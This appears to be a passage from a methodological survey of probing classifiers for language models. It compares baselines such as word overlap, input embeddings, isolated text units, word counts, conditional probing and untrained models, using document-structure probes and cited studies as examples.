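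The researchers measured vocabulary overlap as the percentage of distinct words that two sets share. Accuracy correlated with this percentage and with similarity in sentence length at the word where a sentence becomes ungrammatical and at the final punctuation mark, but not at the word just before the error. The study presents the coefficients only in a chart, so the strength of the relationship is hard to state precisely. After the researchers removed the contribution of similarity, average accuracy remained well above that of probes trained on shuffled labels.

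Word overlap did not correlate with probe accuracy before the error, which suggests that shared vocabulary helps a probe transfer something it has already learned but does not create accuracy by itself. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a probe has nothing to detect before the error. Its accuracy there stayed within three points of the shuffled-label level, which leaves little variation for any measure to correlate with.

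A linear probe can fully use this kind of overlap without multiplying two vectors, because a direction learned from certain words works best on new examples that contain those words. All the papers in the document-structure study come from one platform, and many probably use the same headings and technical terms. Testing the probes on papers from another field would show how much they depend on familiar vocabulary.

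### Overlap as part of the structure

One could object that word overlap is not a confound. Authors repeat words within a section because the section is about something, and TextTiling works because readers perceive this repetition as a topic. A model that uses shared words to connect a paragraph with its heading would be using evidence that the author put there. On this view, removing the overlap would also remove information that readers need to follow the text.

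The objection is convincing when the claim is that a model represents which passages share a topic, but much less so when the claim is about an outline. The outline puts U4, on ethics approval, under "Methods", although the two share no words, and separates U10 from "Data", although U10 mentions data. The position of the headings determines both placements. A high score that depends on word overlap would show that the vectors contain information about topical similarity, which a word count can also measure.

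If a probe still separates true from false parents when the true pairs share no words and the false pairs do, word overlap cannot explain its success. This test is deliberately hard, and failing it would not prove that the model lacks a representation of the outline. The model could represent the hierarchy well and still place paragraphs with similar vocabulary close together. A probe trained on ordinary pairs might then rely on vocabulary because it is usually enough to identify the parent.

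Matching true and false pairs for overlap is a milder alternative. Like matching for length, it can remove some of the structure along with the cue, because a heading that summarises its section well will share words with it. The remaining pairs would include more stock headings and more paragraphs that stray from their topic, so accuracy on them could underestimate how well a model represents typical documents.

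## Controls that take away the context

Matching pairs for length or word overlap controls for one cue at a time, and only for cues the researcher has thought of. A more general approach is to remove the context needed to determine the structure, then measure how well a probe still does. Researchers commonly do this by training the probe on input embeddings alone, running the trained model on each text unit separately, or replacing the model's vectors with counts from the raw text.

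Each control uses the same labels and test data but a new probe trained on the reduced input. Reusing the original probe would be unfair because its weights were fitted to the original vectors, and it might fail on other vectors for that reason alone.

### What each control removes

A probe on input embeddings uses the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has added any context. It still receives the identity of the tokens and anything that pre-training stored in the embedding table, such as a similarity between "Methods" and "Procedures".

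Buchmann and colleagues' isolated-unit control keeps the trained layers but removes the surrounding document and the unit's position in it. Zhong and colleagues call the same control "node-only". Their model normally reads a list of facts and rules followed by one statement from a proof, and the control leaves out the facts and rules.

A text-only baseline trains an ordinary classifier on counts of the words, characters or tokens in a unit, without using the model. Leaving out the model also removes what it learned about similar words in pre-training, so the classifier can learn about a word only from labelled examples that contain it.

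The table shows what remains of the heading "Errors After Short Sleep" when the probe uses a unit's first and last tokens.

| Control | What the classifier receives | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Vectors for "Errors" and "Sleep" | The two middle words and the rest of the paper |
| Isolated unit | Vectors for "Errors" and "Sleep" after the model has read all four words | The rest of the paper |
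| Word counts | One each of "errors", "after", "short" and "sleep" | Word order, similar words and the rest of the paper |
| Length | The number 4 | All the words and the rest of the paper |

Word counts can beat this kind of input-embedding probe because they include the words in the middle. Averaging the embeddings of all tokens would make the comparison fairer.

### Why isolated units set a higher bar

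The isolated-unit control is usually harder for the full model to beat than input embeddings, because the trained layers still process the words within the unit. In the night-shift paper, U6 might begin with "The" and end with a full stop, but the layers can move information about wristbands and sleep recordings into the vectors of those two tokens. If the model learned in pre-training that such details usually appear in a subsection of the methods, the vectors may even indicate the unit's likely depth.

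The gap between the full model and the model run on isolated units measures only what the surrounding document adds. The gap between the full model and the input embeddings also includes what the layers compute within each unit, so a researcher who reports only this second gap cannot tell whether the model used the surrounding document.

LED is a partial exception because its input embeddings include each token's position in the full document, which the isolated-unit control removes. On a task where that position helps, the input-embedding control could score higher than the isolated-unit control.

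How much a probe can recover without context depends on the labels as much as on the model. Zhong and colleagues found that isolated statements retained a limited signal about the proof graph and that word counts retained even less, with little change from layer to layer. They conclude that the structure their probes recover comes from the model processing the full set of facts and rules. This is plausible, since a statement such as "Anne is kind" could be a given fact in one problem and the final conclusion in another. A stock heading, by contrast, appears in much the same place in every paper.

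### Lexical baselines in edge probing

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) made comparisons with input embeddings a standard part of probing for structure. Its method, edge probing, turns many kinds of sentence analysis into the same task. The probe takes the vectors of one or two marked spans of words and predicts a label, such as the grammatical relation between them. It gets no vectors from outside the spans, so any information about the rest of the sentence has to come through the model's vectors for the spans themselves.

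For each model, they trained the same probe on the closest available vectors without context, and called this the lexical baseline. For BERT, these vectors were the model's own input embeddings for pieces of words. The table gives some of the F1 scores for BERT-large. The last column is the gain over the baseline divided by the baseline's distance from 100.

| Task | Lexical baseline | With context | Gain | Share of errors removed |
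|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 88.1 | 96.9 | 8.8 | 74% |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.2 | 95.4 | 15.2 | 77% |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 75.7 | 91.4 | 15.7 | 65% |
| Real-world relation, such as cause and effect | 56.2 | 82.4 | 26.2 | 60% |
| Attributes of a participant, such as awareness | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 | 14% |

The baseline for part of speech is already high, so context adds only 8.8 points, but this removes about three-quarters of the baseline's errors. The baseline for the attributes of participants is lower, which leaves more room for improvement, yet context helps much less.

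The largest gain from context in the table, 22.1 points for the older model ELMo, was in labeling the relation between two spans. The word "caused" between the spans often helps identify a cause-and-effect relation, but the lexical baseline has no access to words outside the spans. When Tenney and colleagues gave the baseline a simple count of each word in the sentence, it recovered more than 70% of ELMo's gain. Most of the gain therefore depended on which words were outside the spans, not on an analysis of how they fit together.

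They also tried a baseline with limited context, which combined the input vectors of each word and the two words on each side of it. Averaged over the tasks, it closed 79% of the gap between ELMo's lexical baseline and the full model. A similar test for documents would let a model read each unit with only the units just before and after it. That would show how much of a score depends on the nearby text and how much on the wider outline.

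In *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020) removed information in stages from a probe for discourse structure, the tree of relations (such as contrast and elaboration) between parts of a text. For about 40,000 film reviews, the probe predicted 24 features of these trees, including their depth and the number of relations of each kind. The features had a variance of 1, so always predicting the average would give a loss of about 1.

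With fixed word vectors from the FastText method, the loss was 0.699. Replacing them with a random vector for each word, which keeps word identity but removes similarity in meaning, raised it only to 0.724. Most layers of the BERT-type models did better than either. (The study also reports losses in the thousands for a random guesser, but these match the variances of the features before scaling, so they are not comparable.)

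Length may explain part of the random vectors' success. The probe summarises each review with a matrix that adds up contributions from all its tokens, so the entries grow with the review's length. Longer reviews also tend to contain more relations. Zhu and colleagues did not report a length-only baseline, which would have tested this.

### Text-only baselines in recent work

The clearest examples of text-only baselines come from recent studies that probe for safety and factual knowledge rather than text structure. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The probes were over 98% accurate on test data of the same kind as the training data. A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up the evidence from individual words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. These test sets therefore could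 not reveal whether the probes relied on the same words or used anything else.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used XSTest, a test where words are less helpful. Its 450 prompts contrast harmful requests with harmless ones that use the same alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a Python process. Tsatsos trained probes on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and always tested them on types of prompt absent from the training data. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance.

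| Classifier | XSTest |
|---|---|
| Prompt length | 0.508 |
| Single words | 0.679 |
| Single words and word pairs | 0.680 |
| Sequences of 3 to 5 characters | 0.728 |
| Probes on the four models | 0.878 to 0.931 |

The character classifier clearly beat the word classifiers, so comparing the probes only with single-word classifiers would have overstated the probes' advantage. The near-chance average for length is misleading because scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 across prompt types. Length was informative in some types, but in opposite directions.

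Tsatsos then tested the XSTest-trained classifiers on prompts from another collection, OR-Bench. The text-only character classifier fell to 0.640 and the probes to between 0.669 and 0.840. The probes' lead was 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest and 0.03 to 0.20 on OR-Bench. Depending on the model, the character classifier reached 53% to 60% of the probes' above-chance performance on XSTest and 41% to 83% on OR-Bench. The probes' margin over a text-only baseline therefore depends partly on the test set, and one dataset is not enough to establish it.

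The strictest scoring is in Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), which credits a probe only for what it adds to the strongest of four baselines. Kazei asked small models 784 factual questions and used their vectors from just before the first word of each answer to predict how the answer would turn out. One baseline counted the words in the question, and another used numerical features of its text. The third added the subject area, and the fourth also added the expected difficulty. The table shows accuracies in percent for Qwen3-1.7B.

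| What the probe predicts | Most common label | Strongest baseline | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer will be correct | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| The same, for obscure questions only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |
| Whether the model will refuse or answer wrongly | 73.2 | 82.0 | 89.4 | +7.4 |

The probe for correct answers beats always guessing the most common label by 12.4 points, but the strongest baseline accounts for 10.0 of them. The remaining 2.4 points are within the variation between splits of the data. Kazei adds that small gains would tend to be positive even without any signal, since the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of four. The refusal probe's gain is about four times the variation between splits, which is too large to dismiss in this way.

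The standard is somewhat harsh on correctness, because the expected difficulty came from the design of the question set, not the wording of the questions. Still, the strongest baseline differed in each row of the table. A study of document structure could likewise compare its probes with several baselines, such as word counts, length and final punctuation, and report the gain over the best one.

### Subtraction and conditional probing

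All these studies subtract one score from another. If B is the baseline's input, φ(X) the model's vector for text X, and Perf the performance of a trained probe, the difference is

Perf(φ(X)) − Perf(B)

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out a weakness of this measure. Suppose a vector identifies a word's part of speech only when the word itself is ambiguous. Few words are, so the vector would score below a baseline that uses only the word, even though the vector contains exactly the information the baseline lacks.

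Their solution is to give the probe both inputs. Conditional probing computes

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

where the square brackets mean that the two vectors are placed end to end. The zeros only fill the space of the missing vector, and any other constant would do. The model's vector now gains nothing by repeating what B contains and loses nothing by leaving it out.

An invented example shows the difference. The task is to tell main section headings from subsection headings. The baseline is a single number, 1 for a stock heading that usually begins a main section and 0 for anything else. Representations R, S and T are also single numbers.

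| Heading | Main section? | Baseline | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Introduction" | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Methods" | yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Who Works at Night" | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "Mistakes on the Ward" | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "Participants" | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Data" | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Errors After Short Sleep" | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Missing Records" | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

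The baseline alone gets six of the eight headings right, or 75%. The best linear probes on the other inputs score as follows.

| Representation | Accuracy alone | Minus the baseline | Accuracy with the baseline | Conditional gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 75% | 0 | 75% | 0 |
| S | 75% | 0 | 100% | +25 |
| T | 62.5% | −12.5 | 87.5% | +12.5 |

R and S are equally accurate, and subtraction gives both a score of zero. But R only copies the baseline, while S identifies the two main headings that the baseline misses. T identifies only one of them, so subtraction gives it a negative score even though it adds information.

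Hewitt and colleagues measure performance in bits rather than accuracy. For a family V of possible probes, such as all linear ones, they define

H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(Y | R) that any probe in V can reach

where Y is the label, R is any input and p is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. This is the uncertainty that remains after the best probe in the family has used R. Conditional probing then estimates H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X)). In the example, the baseline leaves 0.69 bits of uncertainty per heading. Adding R leaves this unchanged, and adding S reduces it to zero.

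In ELMo, with the input embeddings as the baseline, subtraction gives the first contextual layer 0.20 bits of information about part of speech and the second 0.16, which suggests that the second layer has lost information. Conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20, a smaller drop, because much of the lost information was already in the input embeddings. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, conditional probing also showed that the part-of-speech information added by context lasts into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. For names and sentiment, the two methods gave the same pattern across layers.

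For sentiment in ELMo's first layer, the conditional figure was 0.17 and the subtracted one was 0.18. In theory, the conditional figure can never be lower, because an ideal probe can ignore the baseline. The difference is tiny, but it shows that real probes can fall short of the ideal, perhaps because the combined input is twice as long and easier to overfit.

Conditional probing would be useful for the smallest gaps in the document-structure study. LED's 0.9-point lead over isolated units on the parent task is a net figure. Reading the full paper may add information about the outline while making some details of the unit harder to extract. Conditional probing with the isolated-unit vectors as B would measure the added information separately. The probe for a pair would then have 6,144 inputs instead of 3,072, so it would need careful checks for overfitting.

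### Does a representation contain more than the text?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a more basic objection to comparing representations. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about a label T from knowing a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H here is ordinary entropy, with no limit on how complicated the probe may be. To put the figure in context, they use a control function c that strips the context from a vector, for example by replacing it with a fixed vector for the same word. The information gain is

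G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

In theory, G cannot be negative, because c only discards information. In practice, Pimentel and colleagues estimate G by training one probe on R and another on c(R). Hewitt and colleagues note that this estimate is simply the difference between the two probes' losses.

They tested a multilingual version of BERT in 11 languages. Its estimated gain over FastText vectors for part of speech was positive in only five languages, and ranged from −0.13 bits in Turkish to 0.27 in Korean. The negative values reflect imperfect probes, since the true gain cannot be below zero. For grammatical relations, the gain was positive in every language, but at most 0.55 bits, or 12% of the total uncertainty about the label.

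In English, BERT's gain for part of speech depended heavily on the control. It was 0.16 bits over FastText but 0.41 bits over randomly initialised vectors trained only on the labelled data. The gain over FastText was smaller because FastText had already learned some grammar from its own training text. A model's input embeddings also come from pre-training, so using them as a control can reduce the measured gain in the same way.

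The theoretical objection starts from an assumption about BERT: two different sentences never produce exactly the same vectors. If so, the vectors determine the sentence, and some function could recover it from them. Processing can never add information about a label, whether it turns the sentence S into vectors or the vectors back into the sentence. Therefore

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S)

and the two quantities are equal. BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. With a perfect probe, Pimentel and colleagues argue, the gain would tell us how much context matters in the language and nothing about the model. The same reasoning applies to an outline. If the text of a paper determines which paragraph belongs under which heading, any set of vectors from which the text can be recovered contains that information too.

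Hewitt and colleagues accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. In their example, an encrypted document and its decrypted version have the same mutual information with the document's topic, because mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to break the code. The decrypted version is still far more useful because the code no longer has to be broken. On this view, probing measures how much information a limited family of probes can extract, and a model's layers can increase that amount without adding any information in Pimentel's sense.

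The sibling task shows how much the two measures can differ. If each unit's vector identifies which of two parents it has, and all four combinations occur equally often, the two vectors together determine the answer and so have 1 bit of mutual information with it. A linear probe on the joined vectors extracts 0 bits because it cannot check whether the parents match, while a probe with a hidden layer can extract the full bit.

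Pimentel and colleagues anticipate much of this reply. They acknowledge that BERT may make information easier to extract, but say that ease of extraction is hard to define and urge others to define it more rigorously. Measuring information relative to a family of probes is one such definition, but it makes every result depend on the chosen family, and Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid saying which family is correct. A claim that a model "encodes the outline" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the kind of probe that can recover the outline.

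According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent ways to choose a probe if the control is randomised. Input embeddings, isolated units and word counts are not random, so this result does not show that they are interchangeable with label controls.

### What a small gap rules out

If input embeddings score almost as well as the full model, the full model's score is not good evidence that the layers computed the structure. If the probe scores almost as well when the model processes each unit in isolation, the score depends little on the rest of the document, though the layers may still compute a great deal within each unit. If word counts score almost as well, the score does not require a language model, and there is little practical reason to use the probe as a detector on similar data.

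A small gap does not show that the model lacks a representation of structure. The cue and the representation may give the same answers on the test data, or the representation may take a form that the probe cannot read. The vectors may also contain new information but have lost some of what the baseline contains, which would keep the gap small. A gap can also be small but real, as Sun and Kazakov found with tool-calling agents.

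Even a large gap does not necessarily show that a model represents the hierarchy above the paragraph. On the position task, for example, a probe could often identify the last paragraph of a section if the paragraph's vector indicated that a heading comes next, which is information about only one neighbouring unit.

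## Comparisons with untrained models

The controls in the previous section keep what the model learned but remove the surrounding text. An untrained model instead receives the whole text, but some or all of its weights are random.

### Which weights to reset

The most thorough comparison resets every weight in the model, including the word vectors. *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?* (Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, 2019) does this with BERT. The difference in probe performance between the reset and trained models measures everything that pre-training contributed.

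Buchmann and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and reset only the layers. This is a better control than a full reset for testing whether the layers compute structure, because after a full reset the gap in probe scores between the trained and untrained models also includes the effect of what the embeddings learned in pre-training.

A third version places a random recurrent network on top of trained word vectors, whatever the architecture of the model under study. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, used this method to measure how well a probe can perform when the encoder combines word vectors without having learned how. The idea is older than language models and is also used in reservoir computing, where engineers fix a random recurrent network and train only the output layer.

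### What random layers pass on

A random layer changes the numbers in a vector but need not destroy the information in them. Take a word vector x and a random matrix W with at least as many rows as columns. For any weights w that a linear probe might put on x, there are almost certainly weights v that give the same score after the transformation:

v·(Wx) = w·x for every x

A linear probe can identify words as well after a random linear layer as before it. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, which can make some words harder to tell apart. But a Transformer adds each layer's output to the running vector, so the original token vector remains part of the sum, along with any position vector.

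Even a random lookup table gives each word its own vector, so it preserves word identity. But similar words no longer have similar vectors, so the probe has to learn each word's label separately.

A recurrent network also passes on neighbouring words. Without its nonlinear steps, it updates its state h at each word by

hₜ = R hₜ₋₁ + W xₜ

which gives

hₜ = W xₜ + R W xₜ₋₁ + R² W xₜ₋₂ + …

Each earlier word passes through a different matrix, so the state can carry information about word order. If R shrinks vectors, the further back a word is, the less it contributes to the state.

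The night-shift paper shows how this can help with structure. Let x be 1 for a heading and 0 for a paragraph, with W = 1 and R = 0.5. As the network reads the ten units below the title, its state is 0.33 at U7, the only paragraph that follows another paragraph, and between 0.50 and 0.79 at the other four paragraphs. A threshold of 0.4 therefore picks out the paragraphs directly after a heading, which would help on the position task even though the network is untrained and has no representation of the outline.

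Wieting and Kiela quote a more generous interpretation from Conneau and colleagues, that some architectures "encode priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". This is true in the limited sense that a recurrent network gives more weight to nearby words, which are often related. But the probe still has to learn from labelled examples which words and neighbouring words go with each label, so a high score does not mean that the architecture contains grammar or an outline.

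### The amount of probe training data

Zhang and Bowman (2018) showed in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* how much the comparison depends on the probe's training data. They trained LSTMs, a common kind of recurrent network, on translation, language modelling and two other tasks, and compared them with LSTMs whose weights, including the word vectors, were all random.

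The probes had one hidden layer. For each word in Wall Street Journal articles, they predicted the part of speech, from 45 possible tags, and the supertag, from 1,327 detailed categories that describe how a word combines with the words around it.

The table gives accuracies in percent. The trained network is a bidirectional language model that learned from 63 million sentences. Both networks' scores come from the first recurrent layer. The word-only rule gives each word its most frequent label.

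| Task | Share of probe data | Word-only rule | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertag | 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| Supertag | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertag | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network is only 3 points behind the trained network on part of speech. The word-only rule ignores context, so a network's gain in accuracy over that rule roughly measures what the surrounding words contribute. By this measure, the untrained network achieves 56% of the trained network's gain on part of speech and 64% on supertags. With 1% of the data, the untrained network falls below the word-only rule on both tasks, while the trained network loses only 2 points on part of speech.

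Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probes on the untrained network were memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their labels. To test whether the vectors made this possible, they trained other probes to predict a neighbouring word from a single vector. These probes were more accurate on the untrained networks than on any trained one. If tagging depended only on knowing the neighbours, the untrained networks should also have been better for tagging. They were not, so the trained networks must have provided something more useful than exact word identities.

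Buchmann and colleagues trained all their parent probes on 46,976 pairs. Repeating the experiment with a few hundred pairs would be an easy way to test whether the narrow gap between trained and untrained models widens. The untrained control's performance would probably drop less than it did for Zhang and Bowman, because its embeddings still group similar words together.

### Random encoders for whole sentences

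Wieting and Kiela combined pre-trained word vectors using three methods with random, untrained parameters, and trained only a linear classifier on the result. The simplest multiplies each word vector by a random matrix and pools the results. The second uses a random LSTM, and the third uses an echo state network, which is a random recurrent network scaled so that the influence of older words fades.

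On ten practical tasks, such as classifying reviews and detecting paraphrases, the trained encoder InferSent beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points on average. Skip-thought, which took about a month to train, scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, although it used older word vectors.

Wieting and Kiela also warn against comparing encoders of different sizes. On a question-classification task, an average of word vectors, with 300 numbers per sentence, scored 81.5%, while the random matrix method, with 4,096 numbers, scored 88.8%. With average pooling, the random matrix could not give a linear classifier any new information. A gain like this must therefore come from a nonlinear step, such as taking the maximum over words, or from easier training.

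They then ran the probing tasks of Conneau and colleagues. Jawahar and colleagues ran the same tasks on BERT-base, using the vector of a special token at the start of each sentence. The table shows accuracies in percent. The BERT scores are from the layer where the trained model did best, and the untrained score is the trained score minus the gap that Jawahar and colleagues report.

| Task | Chance | Averaged word vectors | Random LSTM | Echo state network | Untrained BERT | Trained BERT |
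|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, six bands | 20.0 | 60.5 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 92.3 | 96.2 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.1 | 87.5 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 0.2 | 69.8 |
| Depth of the grammatical tree | 17.9 | 32.0 | 35.6 | 36.9 | 28.3 | 41.3 |
| Whether two adjacent words are swapped | 50.0 | 50.0 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 49.9 | 87.0 |

The random recurrent encoders preserve words well, along with some of their order. Probes on untrained BERT predict sentence length very well but are at chance on words and word order, probably because random attention makes the first token's vector roughly an average over all the tokens. Any single word contributes very little to that average, but the average of the position vectors depends only on the number of tokens, so it reveals the length. It is therefore fair to say that random layers preserve word identity in each token's own vector, but not necessarily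 in a single vector representing the whole sentence.

Untrained BERT's score on length stays between 90.9% and 92.5% at every layer. The trained model's score falls from 96.2% in layer 3 to 69.5% in layer 12, and the untrained model scores higher from layer 6 onwards. Jawahar and colleagues suggest that training makes the model store more complex information, and that it captures simple features less well as a result.

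On the word task, trained BERT leads fully reset BERT by almost 70 points, although both models receive the words as input. Some of this lead may come from the trained embeddings and some from layers that learned to collect information in the first token. A full reset removes both, whereas resetting only the layers would separate their effects.

### A random baseline for syntax trees

Hewitt and Manning built their untrained baseline by passing ELMo's trained word vectors through a random recurrent layer of the same size as ELMo's. The baseline recovered 59.8% of the edges in the grammatical trees, compared with 77.0% for ELMo's first trained layer. This comparison isolates the effect of training better than the one with BERT-large, which also differs from the baseline in architecture and word vectors.

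The random layer achieved about two-thirds of the trained layer's gain over the word vectors alone. Much of that gain therefore requires no grammar. Hewitt and Manning inspected the random layer's trees and found mostly chains of neighbouring words with simple deviations.

They also tried mixing words without a network, by giving each word an average of all the word vectors in the sentence, with the weight halving for every word of distance. This scored 51.7%, so the random layer did more than average nearby words. The difference may be because the layer processes the words on the left and right separately, while the average treats both sides alike.

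The depth probes correctly picked the root of the tree in 54.3% of sentences from word vectors alone, 64.4% with the random layer and 86.5% with the trained layer. The 54.3% figure is probably high because the root is usually a verb.

### Why the two controls can rank differently

Buchmann and colleagues' untrained control keeps the whole paper but removes the trained layers, while their isolated-unit control keeps the trained layers but removes the rest of the paper. Either control could therefore score higher, and on the sibling task, the higher-scoring control differs between the two models.

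| Layers | Input | LED | LongT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Whole paper | 64.93 | 65.85 |
| Trained | One unit at a time | 60.26 | 50.79 |
| Random | Whole paper | 58.36 | 57.41 |
| Random | One unit at a time | no result | no result |

The first and second rows differ only in the surrounding paper, and the first and third differ only in the training of the layers. The second and third rows differ in both, so the gap between them can't be attributed to either difference alone.

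In LED, trained processing of each unit contributed slightly more than document positions and random mixing did. The order was reversed in LongT5, probably because the probe on isolated units, which did not use the input embeddings, was poorly trained.

The training settings may have contributed to this. LongT5's probes used a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times LED's. The batch size was 4 for whole papers and 64 for isolated units. If both batch sizes are measured in pairs, the probes on isolated units took a sixteenth as many training steps per pass through the data as those on whole papers.

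The missing combination, LongT5 with random layers given one unit at a time, would be easy to add. If random layers pass nothing useful between units, the model should score about the same with single units as with the whole paper. A clearly lower score with single units would mean that even random layers carry some useful information from the surrounding text.

### The context-only hypothesis

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) argue in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features* that no known baseline settles whether a representation contains linguistic structure. Under their alternative explanation, the context-only hypothesis, the probe learns the task only from the identities of neighbouring words. They want studies to rule this out before claiming to have found structure.

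They first showed that the hypothesis is plausible for BERT-base and ELMo. Given the vector of one word, a probe had to name another word up to three places away, out of 8,282 possibilities. At BERT's best layers, it named the next word 62.3% of the time, the previous word 51.2%, words two places away 24.2% and words three places away 14.7%. With the input embeddings, it succeeded between 6% and 12% of the time. The 62.3% is high, given that the probe named the word itself only about 85% of the time.

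Kunz and Kuhlmann consider a random contextual encoder a stronger baseline than random word vectors, random labels or input embeddings, because it can contain the same context as the trained model. But they argue that outperforming it is not enough to show that the trained model encodes the structure in question. The trained model may store the context in a more convenient form, store different parts of it, or contain other useful features unrelated to that structure.

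Zhang and Bowman's early experiment counts against explaining probe accuracy by the identity of neighbouring words, because probes on their untrained networks identified the neighbours better than probes on trained networks but predicted tags worse. Kunz and Kuhlmann could answer that exact identity is too strict a measure, since they note that a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, would often be almost as useful. The two explanations then become hard to separate, because recording only that an article comes before a word already involves sorting words into grammatical classes.

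Another common argument is that a weak probe can succeed only if the structure is already easy to read. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested this on two tasks, naming the type of a grammatical link and deciding whether one word is the head of another. They compared BERT's sixth layer with its input embeddings and reduced the number of training examples from 4,096 to 64. The input embeddings did better with up to 1,024 examples on the first task and up to 512 on the second. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that the probes begin with simple clues, such as the word "the", which are easier to recognise before context changes the vectors.

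This seems to contradict Zhang and Bowman, who found that less data helped the trained model, but the results are compatible if trained embeddings are best with very few examples and trained layers are better with more. Even 1% of Zhang and Bowman's data was roughly 9,500 labelled words, many more than 1,024. Their untrained networks also had random word vectors, which are much less useful to a probe than trained embeddings.

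Vector size matters too. Kunz and Kuhlmann joined two copies of ELMo's word vectors end to end, matching the size of its first recurrent layer without adding information. The doubled vectors beat that layer with up to 2,048 examples but finished far behind it, at 72.9% against 85.7%.

### Removing test items that a probe can memorise

*Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) is the best reply I have found to the worry about strong random baselines. They examined 17 datasets for edge probing, the method of Tenney and colleagues, and found that many test items also appear in the training data, often with only one label. A simple lookup of such items would correctly label 97.1% of one part-of-speech test set and 68.0% of a test of whether two words have a grammatical link.

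Removing repeated items reduced accuracy more for randomly initialised versions of BERT and RoBERTa than for the trained versions on 11 of the 17 datasets. On a test of dividing sentences into phrases, a probe with a hidden layer lost 10% of its accuracy with trained BERT and 32% with random BERT. Some of the apparent strength of random encoders therefore came from repeated items.

This does not refute the context-only hypothesis, because a trained model could still do better on new items by storing neighbouring words more usefully. The reply is also weakest on the task most like parenthood, which is to detect whether two words are grammatically linked. In both datasets for that task, the random encoders lost slightly less accuracy than the trained ones.

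Kunz and Kuhlmann accept conclusions about how easily a probe can learn a task from a representation. I think this standard is reasonable for document structure too. Comparing a trained model with an untrained one can show that training makes the outline easier to recover, but not what form the information takes.

The hypothesis that probes rely on traces of nearby words is a bigger problem for some document tasks than for others. A trace of the next heading may be enough to solve the position task. For the parent task, the heading above a late paragraph may be hundreds of tokens away, and in BERT's vectors, information about exact words fades within three tokens. A long-document model may still carry heading words that far, so a study would have to test for this directly, for example by training a probe to predict the heading from a paragraph's vector.

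### Random weights in current models

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, applied the control to recent models, looking for concepts such as animals or emotions. Their method keeps only the sign, plus or minus, of each number in a token's vector. For a concept with 50 example words, it scores each dimension of the vector by

score = (1 + |p − q|) / 2

where p is the share of the concept's words with a plus sign in that dimension and q is the share among other words. A concept counts as found if a dimension reaches 0.75. The model reads each token alone, so the surrounding text has no effect.

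The table compares trained models with randomly initialised ones. The last column gives the threshold that only 5% of random sets of 50 words exceed in the trained models.

| Model | Trained score | Random-weight score | Concepts found with random weights | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 | 0.646 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 | 0.631 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 | 0.651 |

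Almost all the concepts disappear with random weights. Nalagatla and colleagues also searched for concepts without using example words, and the only one they found in the random models grouped "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". They contrast this with *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers* (2025), in which sparse autoencoders produced clean-looking features even from untrained models. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn to describe a vector as a combination of a few features.

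The random-weight scores are still above 0.5, which Nalagatla and colleagues attribute to similarities between input embeddings that persist through random layers. This may be right for Mistral, but the best of many dimensions would score above 0.5 by chance. With 50 words and 2,560 dimensions, as in Qwen, coin flips would give a best score of about 0.63. Chance alone can therefore explain the scores for Qwen and Gemma. This comparison is tentative. The study's main results list higher scores for the same trained models, between 0.85 and 0.88, so the control may use a different average.

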